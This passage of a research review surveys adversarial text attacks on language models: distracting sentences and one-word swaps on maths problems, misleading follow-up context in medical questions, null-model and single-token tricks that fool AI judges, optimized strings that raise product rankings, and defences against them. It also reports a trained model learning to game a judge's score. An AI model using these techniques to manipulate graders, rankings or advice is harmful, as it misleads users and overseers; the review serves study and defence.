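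The fact about cats can't be read that way. In a problem about coin flips, V3's answer changed from the correct 7/128 to 7/32. In a third example, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. V3's answer for Bob's weight changed from 171.43 to 160 after the suggested number was added. A study could easily miscount this change, which was a correction. If Bob weighs 160, Jim weighs 40, and 160 − 120 = 40, a quarter of Bob's weight.

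On a geometry problem, R1 first found the right answer, 61, in 2,346 tokens. When the prompt suggested a number near 175, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions and finally gave 175, citing the hint in the problem. A leading question like this lies between irrelevant text and an instruction, since it doesn't tell the model what to answer, but a student might also take it as a clue.

### Longer replies

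Longer replies cost more even when the answer is right. With text added to the prompt, R1's reply was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28.0% of cases and more than twice its original length in 16.2%. The figures were 26.4% and 9.9% for OpenAI's o1, and 42.2% and 32.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

The study doesn't report the same figures for repeated runs of the unedited problems, so the noise floor is unknown and could be high. If the natural logarithm of a reply's length had a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs, replies would commonly be about 50% longer or a third shorter than usual. A second run of the same prompt would then be more than 1.5 times as long as the first in 24% of cases and more than twice as long in 11%. Those percentages are close to the result for o1, but the smaller model's figures are harder to explain as noise.

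Other irrelevant text can have the opposite effect. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiments, a long passage before the question made models reason less. An attacker who wants long replies therefore has to choose the text carefully.

### Later tests of irrelevant text

*Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, an article by the AI developer tools company Weights & Biases, describes a later version of the CatAttack study with 1,000 GSM8K problems and more models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. Some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. A relative increase can be this large because the starting rate is small. For example, a rise from 0.5% to 4% is a 700% increase but adds only 3.5 wrong answers per 100 problems.

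The strongest models now seem harder to mislead with altered mathematics problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied several kinds of text edit to problems from the AIME contest. Frontier models were largely resilient, although Claude refused to answer many of the edited prompts. Open-weight models failed in several ways. The edits were fixed in advance, however, and an attacker who searched for weaknesses in a specific model might do better.

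### Changing one word

CatAttack's additions are meant to work on any problem. In *MSCR*, Sun, Dai and Ye (2025) instead searched for a separate edit to each question. Their program swapped one word for a similar one, such as a name for a pronoun, and kept trying replacements until the model gave a wrong answer or the candidates ran out. A second language model then confirmed the error. The researchers ran the search on 12 open models and tested two commercial models on the edited questions it had found using Gemma 3 27B. The table shows accuracy before and after the edits for four of the open models and both commercial ones.

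| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 75.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4 | 75.6 | 93.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.9 | 65.4 | 57.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 85.9 | 36.0 | 76.2 | 49.8 |
| OpenAI o3, edits found on Gemma | 97.4 | 81.5 | 98.2 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o, edits found on Gemma | 96.3 | 79.1 | 76.0 | 68.2 |

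For the open models, the "after" figures are worst-case accuracies over all the replacements tried. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the search stopped at the first wrong answer, so accuracy would fall even if the edits had no effect. A 40-word question with three candidates for each word allows 120 attempts. A model with only a 0.2% chance of a random mistake on each attempt would fail at least once on 21% of such questions (1 − 0.998¹²⁰), about as many as Gemma lost on GSM8K. The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times, which makes the average more precise but leaves this bias in place. Running each successful edit again would have removed the bias.

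Luck on Gemma can't explain the results for o3 and GPT-4o, because nobody searched for edits on those models, but changes in the questions' meaning might. A replacement word can fit a sentence without preserving its sense. In "She sold five eggs", "bought" fits as well as "sold" but changes the answer. If the researchers left a question unedited when the search failed on it, o3's drop in accuracy on GSM8K is 78% of Gemma's. Such a high rate would be surprising if the edits were harmless synonyms, since o3 normally gets more than 97% of these questions right, but not if many edits changed the correct answer and o3 solved the edited questions correctly.

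The confirmation step gives some protection against edits that change the right answer, but it relies on another language model to recognise them. Human reviewers in CatAttack rejected 40% of the edits they examined, even though GPT-4o had been told to keep the problems intact. MSCR had no similar check, so its results don't show how often a harmless one-word change misleads a strong model.

Replies also became longer, by 78% on GSM8K for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and by 114% for Gemma 3 4B, but by only 9% for Gemma 2 9B. Selection may account for part of this, because the search keeps wrong replies and models often write more when they have difficulty with a problem.

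### Misleading context in medical questions

Irrelevant sentences and synonyms give a model no reason to change its answer, but attackers can also supply text that gives a plausible reason for the wrong one. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* with MedQA-Followup, which uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. A model answered each question, then received a follow-up message and answered again.

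Some messages only asked the model to reconsider. Others reported that someone preferred a wrong option, or supplied 4 to 10 sentences of medical background supporting a wrong option. GPT-4.1 wrote this background under instructions to keep it medically accurate and not to contradict the right answer. One version presented the text as evidence to consider, and another as a search result from a medical knowledge base. The table shows accuracy after the second answer.

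| Follow-up message | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 84.7 |
| Request for a brief review | 91.3 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
| Request to check assumptions | 69.6 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 84.9 |
| Senior clinician prefers a wrong option | 54.0 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 75.3 |
| Background supporting a wrong option | 29.9 | 49.0 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
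| Similar background, from a knowledge base | 13.5 | 47.8 | 32.5 | 27.6 |

Claude's 13.5% is below the level of guessing, so the background text steered it towards a particular wrong answer rather than just confusing it. All the models ran at temperature zero, and a request for a brief review hardly changed their scores, so random variation can't explain drops of this size. Claude was also unusually likely to abandon its first answer, losing more than 20 points when asked only to check its assumptions. It ran without its extended reasoning mode, which might have improved its results.

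The two GPT models mostly kept their answers when given an opinion alone but changed them when given an argument. A persuasive paragraph may therefore still mislead a system that has learned to discount appeals to authority.

Manczak and colleagues conclude that models cope much better with misleading text in the original question than in a later message. Their evidence is mixed. They tested wrong suggestions in both places, though in different words. Claude's average accuracy fell from 89.3% when the suggestion came with the question to 48.6% when it came afterwards, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 92.1% to 89.5%. GPT-4.1's large losses came from misleading background text, which the researchers tested only in a later message.

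These messages are much more than small edits, and the model's mistake is partly understandable, since doctors should also consider new evidence. The result matters because many medical systems look up documents and add them to the prompt. Someone who can insert a one-sided but accurate document into the collection may change the advice without contacting the system's users.

### AI graders and product rankings

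An AI judge has to read text from people who want a good mark, so its designers can't just remove untrusted text from the prompt. Someone who studies the judge can cause much larger errors than the accidental ones covered in earlier sections.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every request and answers none of them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares each reply with one from a reference model, the null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length. The researchers designed the reply to exploit the layout of the judge's prompt and did not need to know the benchmark's questions. This judge is now old, but the experiment showed that a leaderboard position can reflect a weakness in the judge when a developer has an incentive to look for one.

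Having a reference answer doesn't always prevent such errors. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that judges often accepted replies that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. They noticed the problem when they used a judge to train another model, and the training run failed because the model learned to produce short openings of this kind, which the judge rewarded. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it can find the same weaknesses an attacker would, even when no one is trying to fool the judge.

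*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models used as judges are still swayed by the position of an answer and by appeals to authority.

Sellers have a similar incentive when an assistant ranks their products. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) added a short optimized string of text to one product page in a catalogue of fictional coffee machines. The assistant had rarely recommended that machine because it was expensive and the user wanted something affordable. With the string, it usually became the top recommendation, although its price and features were the same. Kumar and Lakkaraju found the string using an open model's internals, which a seller couldn't access with most commercial assistants.

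A product description that flatters the product in ordinary language is harder to classify. Advertisers have always done this, and a recommendation based on a true and relevant claim isn't an error. The clearest evidence of manipulation is a change in ranking caused by text that a human buyer would learn nothing from about the product.

### Defences

Filters can remove some manipulated text before the model reads it. A common type measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to a language model. As Sun and colleagues note, such filters easily catch garbled strings. They would probably miss one-word replacements and CatAttack's additions, because these are ordinary English.

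False alarms also limit how useful a filter is. If few sellers manipulate their product descriptions, even a fairly accurate filter can flag more honest descriptions than manipulated ones.

Another option is to reword untrusted text before using it, which might disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on this defence. Rewording can lower performance on normal inputs, and an attacker may find text that becomes a working attack when reworded.

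According to Weights & Biases, telling the model to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors caused by CatAttack's additions but did not eliminate them. Further training on such examples made some models more robust, but additions that were not in the training data still misled them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues had more success with the narrower problem of judges accepting empty or unfinished replies. After they trained a judge on about 20,000 extra examples of such replies marked as wrong, it accepted almost none of the meaningless replies they tested. Teaching a judge that an opening phrase isn't a solution is easier than anticipating every sentence that might distract a model.

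Designers can also mark which parts of a prompt are untrusted. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tests one way to do this, presenting the untrusted text as the output of a simulated tool. In one check on GSM8K material, using GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the results looked similar with and without this wrapping. The attacks had not been optimized for that setting, so the check is weak evidence either way.

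Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning time makes models harder to attack. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, with no special training against the attacks. In the arithmetic tests, the model had to solve a problem and ignore everything inside a marked part of the prompt. The attacker could write anything there and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. In one version, an attacking program had up to 25 attempts and could learn from the failed ones.

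In many of these tests, the share of successful attacks approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when a model browsed a web page containing misleading instructions. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas many other defences reduce it.

In some cases, though, a little reasoning made attacks more successful at first, perhaps because the model needed it to work out what the attacker wanted. Results were mixed for requests that break a developer's safety rules, because attackers could sometimes find wordings that the rules did not clearly cover. The researchers also tried an attack designed to make the model reason less.

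Many of the attacks were inserted instructions, and in the arithmetic tests the prompt specified exactly which text to ignore. An AI grader has to read the whole essay, so its prompt can't single out text to ignore. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random pseudo-words are separate evidence that reasoning helps against text that contains no instruction. Neither study tested sentences chosen to mislead a model that was already reasoning at length.

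Longer reasoning also makes it more attractive to attack a system by running up its costs. Rajeev and colleagues cite research in which models such as R1 and o1 generated up to 46 times as many tokens when decoy problems were hidden in documents they consulted. A provider can cap reply length, but a low cap will also cut off legitimate replies to difficult questions.

Designers of systems that look up documents could compare the model's answers with and without the retrieved text and send any disagreement to a person. In MedQA-Followup, this check would have flagged most of Claude's misled answers, since Claude had usually answered correctly before it saw the background text. The check would also flag every case in which the retrieved text led the model to correct a wrong answer, so it suits medical advice better than a service that must answer millions of routine questions.

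### Harms outside experiments

The CatAttack, MSCR and MedQA-Followup studies report experiments, and none documents a chosen edit harming a real person or company. Miao and colleagues exhausted a graphics processor and made a model service fail, but they ran the service themselves for the test. Kumar and Lakkaraju's study used fictitious coffee machines. The failed training run that led to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* was a real setback for the researchers, but it involved no attacker.

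Attempts to mislead systems with hidden instructions are better documented. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found 17 research papers online with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. This shows that people with something to gain will try to influence an AI judge, but not that any review changed. Zaremba and colleagues recount a 2024 case in which the security company PromptArmor showed that instructions in a public Slack message could make Slack's AI assistant reveal data from private channels. PromptArmor's researchers demonstrated the flaw on a real product and wanted it fixed.

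Edits chosen to mislead a model would be harder to detect than hidden commands if they contained no instruction. A hidden command clearly shows intent once someone finds it, but an odd synonym or a stray sentence looks like careless writing, and the resulting wrong answer looks like an ordinary model error. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such manipulation is rare.
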